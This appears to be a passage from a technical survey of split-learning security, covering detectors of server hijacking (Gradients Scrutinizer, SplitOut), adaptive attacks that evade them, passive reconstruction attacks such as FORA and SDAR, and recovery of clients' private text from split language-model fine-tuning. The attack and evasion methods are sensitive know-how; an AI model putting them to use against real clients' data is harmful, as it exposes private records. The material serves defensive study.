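The returned gradient has one row for each example in the batch, and the client knows each example's label. Gradients Scrutinizer, the detector that Fu and colleagues published with SplitSpy, compares these rows with one another. An honest server computes them from the labels, so two pictures of cats should receive similar gradients, and a cat and a dog less similar ones. FSHA computes them from a discriminator that doesn't use labels, so pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels should be about equally similar. The client sends only genuine data, so the test does not reduce the accuracy of honest training.

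### Similarity between gradients

Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors u and v point the same way:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Labels affect the similarity between gradients, as the earlier example with cats, dogs and birds shows. An untrained network that gives each class a probability of one third produces the gradient (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33) at its final scores for every cat and (0.33, −0.67, 0.33) for every dog. The gradients for two cats therefore have a similarity of 1, while those for a cat and a dog have a similarity of −0.5.

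SplitGuard could get no information from this untrained network, but comparing pairs of gradients already separates pairs with the same label from pairs with different labels. The difference is smaller at the cut, after the gradients have passed back through the server's layers. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the similarity between gradients with different labels was never negative at the cut.

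### Three measures and one score

At every training step, the client computes the similarity of each pair of gradients in the batch and sorts the results into a same-label set and a different-label set. A batch of 64 has 2,016 pairs, and about 202 of them share a label if there are ten equally common classes. The client then computes three numbers.

1. The set gap G is the average of the same-label set minus the average of the different-label set. It should be larger in honest training.
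2. The fitting error E measures how unsteady training is. The client fits a quadratic curve to the history of each set's average, computes the root mean square distance between the curve and the averages, and takes the mean of the two results. Training against a discriminator is less stable than training a classifier, so hijacking should produce a larger error.
3. The overlapping ratio V compares the ranges of the two sets after the client has removed the extreme values. It is the length the ranges share, divided by the length they cover together. Ranges of 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 share 0.2 and cover 0.6, so V is 0.33. Hijacking should make it larger.

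With the settings that Fu and colleagues chose, the combined score is

score = σ(6(Ĝ·Ê·V̂ − 0.8)),

where σ is the logistic function and

Ĝ = G^0.8, Ê = −ln(9E + e⁻³), V̂ = −ln(0.1V + e⁻¹).

A score below 0.49 counts as evidence of an attack. Two made-up sets of measurements give the following results.

| | G | E | V | Ĝ | Ê | V̂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.47 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
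| Hijacking server | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

The three measures affect the score very unequally. Raising V from 0 to 1 lowers V̂ only from 1 to 0.76. The fitting error can decide the outcome alone, because once E exceeds about 0.106, Ê becomes negative and the score falls far below the threshold, no matter how wide the gap is. Even in a perfectly steady run, an honest server passes only if the gap reaches about 0.19.

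Fu and colleagues set these values on Fashion-MNIST, using the hardest case among all the attacks they studied, and then applied them unchanged to other datasets. Their later tests therefore show that the values work on new images, but not that they work against unfamiliar attacks. Erdoğan and colleagues consider the method fragile because it has so many values to set by hand.

### An error in the proof

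Fu and colleagues also argue that the difference between honest and hijacked gradients is intrinsic, and offer three propositions to prove it. Let X₁ and X₂ be random examples with different labels, and let g(X) be the gradient the server returns for X. Proposition 1 states that if the server runs FSHA, then

E[g(X₁) − g(X₂)] = 0.

The proof traces the gradient back through the discriminator. The derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score is −D. Neither this derivative nor any later factor in the chain rule contains a label. According to the proof, the expected gradient is therefore the same for every label.

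Even when the server's loss doesn't use labels, gradients can still differ between classes, because they depend on the activations, which depend on the image, and pictures of cats differ from pictures of dogs. Without labels in the loss, only the gradient for a given image is sure to stay the same when its label changes. SplitGuard relies on this, since it changes the label and keeps the image.

A small example shows how far the proposition can fail. Suppose the client sends a single activation z, the encoder's outputs cluster around 0, and the discriminator is D(z) = σ(−z²), which is highest at 0. Every cat has z = −1 and every dog has z = 1. The derivative of log(1 − D(z)) is 2zD(z), so the server returns −0.54 for cats and 0.54 for dogs. Both gradients move the activations towards 0, as the attacker wants. The server doesn't use labels to compute these gradients, yet the same-label similarity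 is 1 and the different-label similarity is −1, which gives the largest possible gap of 2.

Proposition 2 is that a classifier's expected gradients differ between labels. The argument is that if they were equal, the centres of the classes would move together and the network would never learn to separate them. This is more plausible, but the proof is written as if the gradient moved the activations directly, when it actually changes the weights. It also shows only that the gradients must differ at some point in training, not at every step. Proposition 3 combines the other two, so it contains the error in Proposition 1.

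Whether the hijacker's gradients are alike across classes therefore has to be tested. In the experiments, they were alike enough for the detector to separate FSHA from honest training on every dataset. This is probably because all the client's activations initially differ from the encoder's outputs in much the same way, so the discriminator pushes them in roughly one direction. If so, the similarity comes from FSHA's early steps and may not appear in every attack that ignores the labels.

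### Detection at step 59

Fu and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet, with batches of 64. The client waits until step 50 to have enough points to fit the curves, and bases each decision on a window of ten steps. The detector caught FSHA on all four datasets at step 59, the earliest step at which it could decide. By then the client had sent activations for 3,776 images, but the attacker's decoder could not yet produce meaningful copies of them.

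The detector worked about equally well on CIFAR-10 when the clients trained in parallel, with 100 clients in SplitFed and 200 in two related methods. It also worked at all four cut positions from the original FSHA study and detected SplitSpy, the attack that evades SplitGuard. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with a different client network, *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* found that Gradients Scrutinizer detected FSHA early enough to ruin the attack's reconstructions.

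Smaller batches give the client fewer pairs to compare. With ten classes, a batch of 16 has 120 pairs, of which only about 12 share a label. At that size the similarities fluctuated more and the scores separated less clearly, although the detector still caught FSHA. Batches of 32 worked as well as batches of 64. Having many classes has a similar effect, because with 100 classes even a batch of 64 contains only about 20 same-label pairs.

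Uneven data also reduced the contrast. When Fu and colleagues drew the share of each class at random, making some classes common and others rare, detection became less reliable on MNIST but not noticeably on CIFAR-10. They judge the method effective in both cases. In a more extreme case, a clinic that treats only one of the diseases in the study could not compute the gap, because all its examples would have the same label and it would have no different-label pairs.

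These results are curves of scores and don't include the share of honest runs that the detector would stop by mistake. That share may also depend on the learning rate. Fu and colleagues trained every network except the discriminator at a rate of 0.00001, while the SplitOut experiments used 0.001. With a rate a hundred times higher, a client's similarities may fluctuate more, which would raise the fitting error of an honest run.

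### Servers that know the detector

A server that knows how the detector works will try to make its gradients depend on the labels. Fu and colleagues based four such attacks on the more stable Wasserstein version of FSHA.

- In the mixed attack, the server trains an honest classifier as well and returns a weighted sum of its gradient and the discriminator's, with a weight of 0.8 on the honest part in the main results.
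- In the label-aware attack, the encoder also learns the agreed task, and the discriminator gives a separate score for each class.
- In the alternating attack, the server sends honest gradients for ten steps, then forged ones for ten.
- In the conditional attack, the server's networks receive the label as an additional input.

Gradients Scrutinizer detected all four on every dataset. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions on CIFAR-10 when the client stopped training and when the attack ran to the end.

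| Attack | Error when the client stopped | Error without a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein FSHA | 0.542 | 0.173 |
| Mixed | 0.532 | 0.267 |
| Label-aware | 0.531 | 0.185 |
| Alternating | 0.533 | 0.230 |
| Conditional | 0.529 | 0.284 |

The disguise lowered the attacker's accuracy somewhat even when nobody interfered, though only a little in the label-aware attack. The score needs more than one measure because the gap and the overlapping ratio did not reveal the label-aware attack on MNIST, and the fitting error did not reveal Wasserstein FSHA on CIFAR-10. The combined score detected both. The fitting error contributed most to detecting the alternating attack.

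On MNIST and CelebA, the mixed attack's gradients resembled those of honest training at first, then began to resemble those of FSHA. Fu and colleagues explain that the classifier learns faster than the discriminator, so the classifier's gradients shrink until the forged part dominates. The weights on the two parts stayed fixed, so the test does not cover a server that adjusts them to keep the parts in balance.

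None of the four attacks directly optimises the detection score. In label-sharing split learning, the server knows both the labels and the gradients it will return, so it can compute the same similarities as the client and, if the client uses the published settings, the same score. Four reasonable disguises failed in the experiments, which is much stronger evidence for the detector than a test against FSHA alone. But it is little evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who can check every gradient against it before sending.

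### SplitOut: a sample of honest gradients

In SplitOut, the client trains the whole network on a small share of its own data, usually 1%, before the joint training begins. It stores the gradients of the first layers as a reference that the server can't see. During the joint training, it checks whether the gradients resulting from the server's replies resemble the stored ones. It treats any that differ enough as suspicious, so it doesn't need to know what an attack looks like.

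Erdoğan and colleagues make the comparison using the local outlier factor (LOF), a standard method for finding unusual data points. LOF tests whether a point lies in a sparser neighbourhood than its neighbours do. It works in four steps.

1. For each point q, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, called the k-distance.
2. Define the reachability distance from p to a neighbour q as the larger of two numbers, the distance between p and q and the k-distance of q.
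3. Define the local density of p as 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours.
4. Divide the average density of those neighbours by the density of p.

The result is close to 1 if points are as dense around p as around its neighbours, and larger if p is isolated. Suppose gradients were single numbers, the honest sample were 10, 11 and 12, and the server's replies produced gradients of 11.4 and 20. SplitOut sets k to one less than the sample size, so here k = 2.

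| Gradient | Average reachability distance | Density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (sample) | 1.5 | 0.67 | – |
| 11 (sample) | 2.0 | 0.50 | – |
| 12 (sample) | 1.5 | 0.67 | – |
| 11.4 (received) | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 20 (received) | 8.5 | 0.12 | 4.96 |

The two received gradients, 11.4 and 20, both have 11 and 12 as their nearest neighbours, and the average density of those neighbours is 0.58. For 11.4, the factor is 0.58/0.67 ≈ 0.88, so it is consistent with its neighbours. For 20, the factor is nearly 5, so the client would flag it.

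A real gradient has thousands of components, but the sample of gradients can still be small. One percent of the data is nine batches for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10. On EMNIST-digits, a larger collection of handwritten digits, three batches were enough to detect FSHA in all 50 attacked runs without flagging any of the 50 honest ones.

A single unusual gradient can occur by chance, so the client takes a majority vote over the last ten. Without the vote, a client using a 1% sample stopped 98% of honest runs on CIFAR-10. When a one-class support vector machine, another standard outlier detector, replaced LOF, it flagged every honest run on CIFAR-10 until the sample reached 75% of the client's data.

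#### Why it works in so many dimensions

Methods based on nearest neighbours often fail with high-dimensional data, because a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away. Erdoğan and colleagues therefore measured the average distances between gradients on CIFAR-10. They found that honest gradients were close to one another, while malicious gradients were farther from the honest ones and farther still from one another.

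Long vectors pointing in unrelated directions would give the same pattern. If the honest gradients are near the origin and the malicious ones have length R, a malicious gradient is about R away from the honest group, while two malicious gradients at right angles are about 1.41R apart. The detector may therefore respond mostly to the length of the malicious gradients. If so, a server that kept them as short as honest ones would be harder to catch, and the experiments don't include such a server.

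### Detection rates

Erdoğan and colleagues tested FSHA, SplitSpy, the attack from *How to backdoor split learning*, and a fourth attack that returned the average of the FSHA gradient and the honest one. They ran each attack 100 times on each of four datasets, along with 100 honest training runs, and watched the first epoch.

| Collection | FSHA, SplitSpy and backdoor detected | Averaged attack detected | Honest runs flagged |
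|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The client detected the three attacks in the first results column after about 1% of the epoch, or ten batches, the fewest that fill the voting window. Detecting the averaged attack took up to 6% of the epoch. SplitGuard's fastest rule was slower against FSHA and flagged far more honest runs on both CIFAR datasets.

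Erdoğan and colleagues say that the false positive rate falls to zero as the client uses more data, but it doesn't fall steadily. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 14% with a 1% sample to 41% with 10%, then fell to 14% with 25% and zero from 50% upwards. With a 50% sample, the client has to train the whole network on half its data.

#### When the client doesn't know the server's network

To train the whole network, the client has to know its architecture, but not the server's weights. Erdoğan and colleagues tested what happens when the client guesses the architecture wrong. The client built its sample with a network of four residual blocks and 1.8 million weights, while the joint training used six blocks and 3.3 million weights.

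With a mismatched architecture and 75% of its data, the client still detected every FSHA run. It wrongly flagged no honest runs on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100, in 50 runs per dataset. With the correct architecture and the same amount of data, it had flagged none on any of the four. The mismatch also increased the amount of data needed, as the client had to use more than half of its data to bring the false-positive rate on the two CIFAR datasets near zero. SplitOut therefore suits a phone or a small clinic much less well than the users Erdoğan and colleagues have in mind, a group of universities or hospitals that can run the network but lack enough data.

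### False alarms among many clients

The false positive rates above are for one client. In a joint project, one alarm may stop everybody, since Fu and colleagues propose that a client that detects hijacking should stop and inform the others immediately. If each of n clients has a false positive rate p and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

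For ten clients at the CIFAR-100 rate, this is 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78.

| False positive rate per client | 2 clients | 10 clients | 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (CIFAR-10) | 4% | 18% | 64% |
| 14% (CIFAR-100) | 26% | 78% | 99.9% |

Poirot and colleagues used fifty clients in their medical experiments, so that number is not extreme. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. Two false alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, ten clients would raise at least one false alarm in 52% of honest runs.

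Treating the clients' false alarms as independent is only an approximation. Clients that take turns train the same layers with the same server, so a run that looks odd to one may look odd to the next. If all ten clients always agreed, the chance of a false alarm would be the same as for one client, 14% on CIFAR-100. The true figure probably lies between 14% and 78%, depending on how much of the error comes from the shared training and how much from each client's own sample.

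The clients could instead stop only when most of them report an attack. With ten independent clients, each with a false-alarm rate of 14%, the chance that at least six raise a false alarm is about 0.1%. But this rule would let a server hijack a few clients and treat the others honestly. A client could also restart training after an alarm and stop for good only after a second one. This would reduce the false-alarm rate from 14% to about 2% if the errors were due to chance, and little would leak in the meantime, because SplitOut needs only ten batches. It wouldn't help if the client's data were unusual, since the second test would probably raise a false alarm for the same reason.

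### Attacks that start late

The detection rates come from attacks that begin with the first batch. A server can also train honestly at first and attack later. Honest gradients change as the network learns, so a sample from the start of training represents later ones poorly. Erdoğan and colleagues tested a delayed attack by starting FSHA in the second epoch. They compared samples from the first and second epochs of the client's own training, again with a vote over ten gradients and 50 runs each.

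| Source of the sample | Share of data | Attacks detected | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First epoch | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| First epoch | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| First epoch | 25% | 100% | 68% |
| First epoch | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| First epoch | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Second epoch | 1% | 96% | 0% |
| Second epoch | 10% | 68% | 0% |
| Second epoch | 100% | 24% | 0% |

With its standard 1% sample, SplitOut flagged every honest run in the second epoch. A client that left the detector running would therefore always stop training with an honest server. A first-epoch sample from half the data eliminated these false alarms in this test, and a small second-epoch sample nearly did. But SplitOut missed more attacks with larger samples, probably because they include a wider variety of honest gradients, so forged ones no longer stand out.

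The client also doesn't know when an attack will begin. For example, the three-stage attack by Yu and colleagues implants its backdoor only in the last stage. To have a matching sample, the client would have to train its own copy for as long as the server stays honest, and by then a copy trained on 1% of the data could differ greatly from the joint network. Erdoğan and colleagues point out that a late start leaves the attacker less time, and that nobody has shown how well alignment attacks work on clients that have already learned a task. *Chronic Poisoning* offers some evidence that they can work on such clients, at least for planting a backdoor.

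Erdoğan and colleagues attribute the same weakness to the earlier detectors. It is less clear that Gradients Scrutinizer has it, because it recomputes the gap from every new batch and doesn't depend on an old sample. If a server switched to FSHA after 5,000 honest steps, the gap should still shrink. The fitting error would help less, because it averages over the whole history. A deviation that lasted 50 steps would contribute only about a tenth of its size. The client could limit the history to recent steps, but would then need to retest the settings.

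### Attacks that keep the agreed task

Every attack in the SplitOut experiments aligns the client's activations with those of a model the server has prepared. Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of hijacking might be harder to detect. One such attack is IBAS, a backdoor attack by Xi and colleagues, which poisons part of a batch and otherwise trains the network as agreed.

Gradients Scrutinizer would struggle to detect a server that replaces one example in a batch of 32, because the replacement affects only 31 of the 496 pairs, or about 6%. The remaining pairs come from honest training on true labels, so the gap would hardly change. SplitOut might do better if the poisoned example produced an unusually large gradient, but the example's effect would be mixed with that of 31 ordinary ones.

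Attacks that reconstruct data are moving in the same direction. Liu and colleagues describe SIA, a 2024 attack in which the server keeps a model for the agreed task and uses it both to supervise the client's layers and to disguise the hijacking. They consider it far less conspicuous than attacks that use only an adversarial loss. SIA resembles the mixed attack that Gradients Scrutinizer caught, so it might not evade that detector. An attack's gradients differ less from honest ones as it follows the agreed task more closely. A server that only analyses the activations it receives sends no false gradients for a detector to find.

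Detectors have developed more slowly than attacks. In an April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues listed only SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut as methods that monitor a server's gradients. They also listed SafeSplit, a monitoring method that protects the server from malicious clients.

### Tasks without class labels

Gradients Scrutinizer needs labels that fall into classes. If a hospital trains a network to predict blood pressure, almost every patient has a different value, so few pairs of patients share a label. The client could group similar values, but it would have to choose the groups and check whether gradients from an honest server follow them. In language models, the label is the next word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands, so most labels occur rarely in a batch.

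SplitOut doesn't use labels in its comparison and could in principle work for any task. It would be hard to use with language models because the client would have to train the complete model, even if only briefly, and many companies adopt split learning because they can't do that. The client would also need the server's starting weights, since fine-tuning begins with a trained model and a sample from a randomly initialised network would look quite different. Liu and colleagues mark every defence in their survey that has been designed for or tested on language models, and none of the three detectors is marked.

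Changes to the protocol can also remove the information a detector relies on. EPSL, which Liu and colleagues present as an efficiency gain, saves bandwidth by combining gradients at the server's last layer before backpropagating them, then broadcasting the result to all clients. A client can't run Gradients Scrutinizer on a combined gradient, because the detector compares the gradients of individual examples. SplitOut could still compare the updates to the client's layers with an honest sample, but the client would have to build that sample with the same kind of combined gradient, which depends on other clients' data.

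## What a server can learn without hijacking

A server that sends only true gradients can still store the activations it receives and try to decode them. Even a perfect detector of false gradients would not protect the client from this.

In FSHA, the server trains the client's layers to suit its decoder. A passive attacker can't do this, so it must build a decoder for layers it has never seen, can't run on its own examples, and can't stop from changing at every training step. Four attacks approach this problem with different resources.

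| Attack | Data the server needs | Labels for those data | Client's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | None | – | Required |
| PCAT | Similar to the client's, possibly including some of them | Required | Helpful |
| FORA | Similar to the client's | Not needed | Not needed |
| SDAR | Similar to the client's | Required | Helpful |

### Searching for the input directly

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, who also designed SplitGuard, published UnSplit first. The server sets up a clone f̃ of the client's layers with random weights and a random guess x̂ for each private example. It then alternates between adjusting x̂ and adjusting the clone's weights, each time to reduce

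‖f̃(x̂) − z‖²,

where z is the activation the client sent. The server needs no data, but many combinations of clone and guess can produce the same z. Semenov and colleagues' proof about rotated data describes an extreme case, in which no amount of searching can tell the right combination from the wrong ones.

UnSplit did about as well as the early stages of FSHA on handwritten digits, but has done badly on photographs. Zhu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 against clients that held between 9 and 15 layers of ResNet-20, and it produced no recognisable image at any depth. It was also slow, because the server has to repeat the search for every batch. One training step took between 70 minutes and almost two hours, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for their own attack. These results come from researchers with a competing method, but *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* independently found the same failure.

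### Copying the client through the server's own layers

PCAT, which Gao and Zhang presented in 2023, exploits the fact that the server's later layers have learned to work with the client's activations, which UnSplit does not use. The server uses its own labelled examples to train a copy of the client, called a pseudo-client, to work with those layers, as in the backdoor attacks *Chronic Poisoning* and IBAS. A pseudo-client that lets the later layers predict the right labels should produce activations much like the real client's. The server then trains a decoder on the pseudo-client's activations, for which it knows the inputs, and applies it to the real client's activations.

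Later studies disagree about whether PCAT requires the server to hold some of the client's private data. Zhu and colleagues write that the server's examples may include such data, while *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* treats this as a requirement and criticises the attack for it. A server that must already hold private examples is a much less plausible threat.

The method's weakness in either case is that the pseudo-client can be useful to the later layers without encoding images as the real client does. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple attack of the same design. The pseudo-client's loss on the agreed task fell to about the same level as the real client's, but the decoder, which worked well on the pseudo-client's activations, failed on the real client's.

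### FORA: matching the activations

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* introduced FORA (feature-oriented reconstruction attack) in 2024, which trains the copy to produce activations with the same distribution as the client's. FORA uses neither labels nor the server's later layers. Two losses measure the mismatch between the distributions. One comes from a discriminator, which the server uses to adjust its own copy, as in the backdoor attack Dullahan. The other is the maximum mean discrepancy, which transforms both sets of activations with several kernel functions and measures the distance between their averages. When training ends, the server trains a decoder on the copy's outputs and applies it to activations saved from the client's last iteration.

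The researchers compared the passive attacks on CIFAR-10, with a MobileNet client cut at one of four depths. They gave PCAT 5% of the client's training images, but gave FORA only 5,000 images from CINIC-10. The table shows structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small regions of two images. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Cut | UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
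|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.926 |
| Layer 2 | 0.101 | 0.642 | 0.830 |
| Layer 3 | 0.104 | 0.291 | 0.622 |
| Layer 4 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.030 |

FORA clearly outperformed both rivals at the first three cuts. At the fourth, it scored lower than both, though it was still slightly ahead on a measure closer to human perception. None of the attacks came close to a faithful copy at that cut.

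The server's data mattered more for faces than for objects. On CIFAR-10, replacing the CINIC-10 images with images from CIFAR-10's own test set left the similarity at 0.83. On CelebA, the similarity rose from 0.476 with faces from another collection to 0.777 with faces from CelebA itself. The researchers suggest that face collections differ in how their makers sampled and aligned the pictures. Medical scans from different hospitals may differ in similar ways. If so, tests that split one collection between client and attacker would overstate the danger.

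In the researchers' test, Gradients Scrutinizer stopped FSHA even though the client switched it on only at iteration 450. FORA kept returning the true gradient, and its images were almost as good as those FSHA produced with no detector running. A client that installed the detector would therefore have blocked FSHA but remained open to FORA, an attack of similar strength.

### SDAR: combining both sources of information

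Zhu and colleagues combined the two approaches in SDAR (simulator decoding with adversarial regularization), which they presented in 2025. Let C be the server's copy of the client's layers, S the server's later layers, which stay frozen while the copy trains, and R the decoder. For shadow examples s with labels y, the copy and the decoder minimise

L(C) = ℓ(S(C(s)), y) − λ₁ log D₁(C(s))

L(R) = ‖R(C(s)) − s‖² − λ₂ log D₂(R(z)).

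ℓ is the agreed loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the discriminators. D₁ learns to distinguish the copy's activations from the client's, so the copy has to imitate the client as well as solve the task. D₂ learns to distinguish decoded private images from real photographs, which lets the server correct its decoder on private activations without having the private images.

Almost all of the improvement comes from D₁. Removing D₁ raised the mean squared error on CIFAR-10 from 0.0212 to 0.0579, while removing D₂ raised it only to 0.0234.

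The next table compares SDAR with PCAT on a ResNet-20 client. Pixel values range from 0 to 1 and, for scale, a blank picture in CIFAR-10's average colour has an error of about 0.06.

| Layers held by the client | SDAR | PCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 |
| 11 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 |
| 13 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 |
| 15 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 |

At the deepest cut (split level 7), PCAT's images were hardly better than a blank picture, while SDAR's were recognisable and only slightly worse than FSHA's. SDAR also worked in less favourable conditions, with an error of 0.0258 when the server didn't know the client's architecture and 0.0297 when the server's dataset was a twentieth the size of the client's. It does need labelled examples from the client's own classes, so a server couldn't use CIFAR-100 to attack CIFAR-10.

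A deeper cut hinders these passive attacks far more than it hinders FSHA, because a passive server can't train the client's layers to keep details that the task doesn't need. But if the cut is beyond 15 layers, the ResNet-20 client would hold more weights than the server, which defeats the purpose of split learning. Even when the client held every convolutional layer, SDAR's error was still falling after 40,000 iterations.

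#### Inferring labels

SDAR also succeeded against label-private split learning. The server also trains a copy of the client's last layers on shadow examples, after replacing some of their labels at random. The random labels keep this copy from memorising the server's data. On CIFAR-10 at split level 7, the image error stayed below 0.025, and the server inferred more than 98% of the private labels correctly. PCAT's label guesses at that depth were no better than chance. Without the random labels, SDAR's accuracy fell sharply, in the worst case to nearly zero.

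A server that infers a client's private labels might also use them to recognise SplitGuard's tests, but Zhu and colleagues did not try this.

### Client-side defences against an honest gradient

Client-side measures are more likely to work against a passive server than against a hijacker. A passive server returns the agreed gradient, so it can't outweigh a distance-correlation penalty by scaling up its own loss.

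Zhu and colleagues reject the penalty as a defence, but their results are more favourable to it than their conclusion. On CIFAR-100, giving it 40% of the weight in the loss raised SDAR's error from 0.0220 to 0.0414, while training accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 94.3%. Doubling the weight to 80% raised the error only to 0.0433 and lowered accuracy to 74.6%. They point out that the images remained recognisable even then, which is a good reason not to rely on the penalty alone.

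*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* likewise describes the effect of three defences on FORA as limited, but its results show a larger effect for noise added to the activations. At the highest noise level tested on CIFAR-10, structural similarity fell from 0.830 to 0.394, while test accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 70.6%. On CelebA, where the task was recognising smiles, noise reduced similarity from 0.476 to 0.140 without lowering accuracy. However, smiles are easy to recognise, and a low similarity score doesn't show that the activations hide a person's sex or identity.

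Adding noise to the client's weight updates worked less well. With a privacy budget of 10, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost eight points, and the similarity was still 0.621.

### Why language models leak more

Most recent work on passive attacks concerns the fine-tuning of language models. In this setting, the client's layers usually start as the first layers of a model that anyone can download or that the server supplied. This gives the server a large advantage, because it doesn't have to build a copy of those layers from scratch, as it does in FORA and SDAR.

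Fine-tuning also changes the weights only slightly, so the server's copy remains useful even when the client never reveals its updated weights (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*). The labels are the text's own tokens (words or parts of words), so recovering them recovers the text.

In the label-private version, the server can learn about that text from both the activations of the client's first layers and the gradient from its last layers.

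In BiSR, which Chen, Qin and colleagues published in 2024, the server first uses a trained decoder to guess the text from the activations, then refines the guess until it also agrees with the gradients. *Gradient Mirage* explains the second step, called gradient matching. The server knows its own output, which is the input to the client's last layers, and has the public version of those layers. It can therefore compute the gradient that a candidate label sequence would produce, and it uses gradient descent on the labels to bring that gradient as close as possible to the one the client sent. Each example in a batch has its own part of the gradient, so the server can solve for each example's labels separately.

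On undefended models, the method recovers nearly all of the client's text. In *Gradient Mirage*, the gradient-matching part of BiSR alone achieved ROUGE-L scores of 0.98 to 1.00 on three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. ROUGE-L measures matching word sequences, and a perfect copy scores 1. Jin and colleagues ran the full attack on four models of 3 to 14 billion weights, using banking requests, other service requests and conversations about mental health. Scores for matching words ranged from 0.95 to 1.00, but these tests gave the server the client's current weights at every step.

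Jin and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no optimisation. The server runs its own output through its copy of the last layers and reads off the predicted tokens. The attack recovered little from the short requests, scoring below 0.13, but scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the longer conversations.

### A gradient that revealed the decoys

A privacy test that covers only the activations can miss this leakage. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) examines a system that had passed such a test. The system uses the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. Its client compresses each activation to 64 numbers, applies a secret rotation and adds noise. The client also hides 32 real rows among 48 decoys. The "returned gradient" of the title is the one the client sends to the server.

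The client's loss ignores the decoys, so its derivative with respect to each decoy is exactly zero. A server can discard every row whose gradient is zero. This test separated real rows from decoys in all 4,096 batches of each of nine training runs.

The text itself leaked much less. A probe trained on the gradients was 0.92 percentage points more accurate at identifying tokens than always guessing the most common one. The decoys therefore failed completely, but the other protections held up fairly well against this probe. Politis and Pappas also tested a shallower configuration that preserved more of the model's quality. All six runs passed the test when the attacker used only activations, but failed it when the attacker combined activations and gradients.

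When the client clipped each row of the gradient and added noise, the zeros disappeared and the attack did no better than guessing. The model's loss on new text rose by only about 0.01. The researchers did not test attacks that combine observations from many training steps, which a real server could easily attempt.

### Activations alone, and with gradients

Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured each channel's contribution to text leakage on an undefended model. They cut GPT-2, a twelve-layer language model, after its sixth layer and attacked 256 passages of 32 tokens. The attacker only watched the traffic. It had the public weights of the client's layers and used them with 32 public passages to learn a linear map from activations back to tokens.

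The attacker lists 32 candidate tokens for each position. It builds the text from left to right, runs the candidates through its copy of the client's layers, and keeps the two partial texts whose activations best match the client's. An attacker that also sees the gradients at the cut uses them to choose half of the candidates. In label-private split learning, the server knows these gradients because it computes them from the gradient the client sends.

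| What the attacker sees | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 94.20% | 13.71% |
| Activations and gradients | 97.38% | 37.77% |

Using the gradients raised the share of correct tokens by about three percentage points, from 94.2% to 97.38%, and nearly tripled the number of perfect passages. The second gain is larger because a passage is perfect only if all 32 of its tokens are correct. If errors were independent, these token rates would predict 0.942³² ≈ 15% and 0.9738³² ≈ 43% perfect passages, close to the measured figures. The benefit vanished when the attacker used a different passage's gradient, so it came from the information in the gradient and not from having a different list of candidates.

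Adding noise as large as the gradient did little to protect the text, as the attacker still recovered 96.83% of tokens. The attacker could recover 94.20% from activations alone, so a defence that removed the gradient channel would still leave most of the text readable.

The choice of score also affects how good a defence looks. Politis and Pappas tested secret mixup, which blends each activation with a decoy in a ratio of three to one. The attacker recovered at most 1.48% of passages exactly, but 83% to 91% of tokens and at least 94% of numbers. For a hospital or a bank, a nearly complete record with the right numbers is a serious leak. The defence also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, by 27% to 32%. The attacker did not adjust for the mixing, and one who did might recover more.

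### Two defences for language models

*Gradient Mirage* tries to make gradient matching fail by having the client send a gradient that no plausible text would produce. The client trains its last layers on the full loss but does not send that gradient to the server. Instead, it computes a second gradient for the server in three steps.

1. It leaves some tokens out of the loss, choosing a different mixture of easy and hard ones over time.
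2. It multiplies each remaining token's loss by a random number between 1,500 and 2,000.
3. It randomly turns the resulting gradient without changing its length. A privacy budget controls how far.

When the server returns the gradient for the client's first layers, the client divides it by 1,750 to undo the average enlargement. The table gives results on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, under the stronger of the two privacy budgets tested. The last column covers a client that trains only its last layers and sends the server no gradient.

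| Model | ROUGE-L, undefended | ROUGE-L, defended | Perplexity, undefended | Perplexity, defended | Perplexity, last layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.96 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 1.00 | 0.07 | 4.38 | 5.30 | 5.44 |

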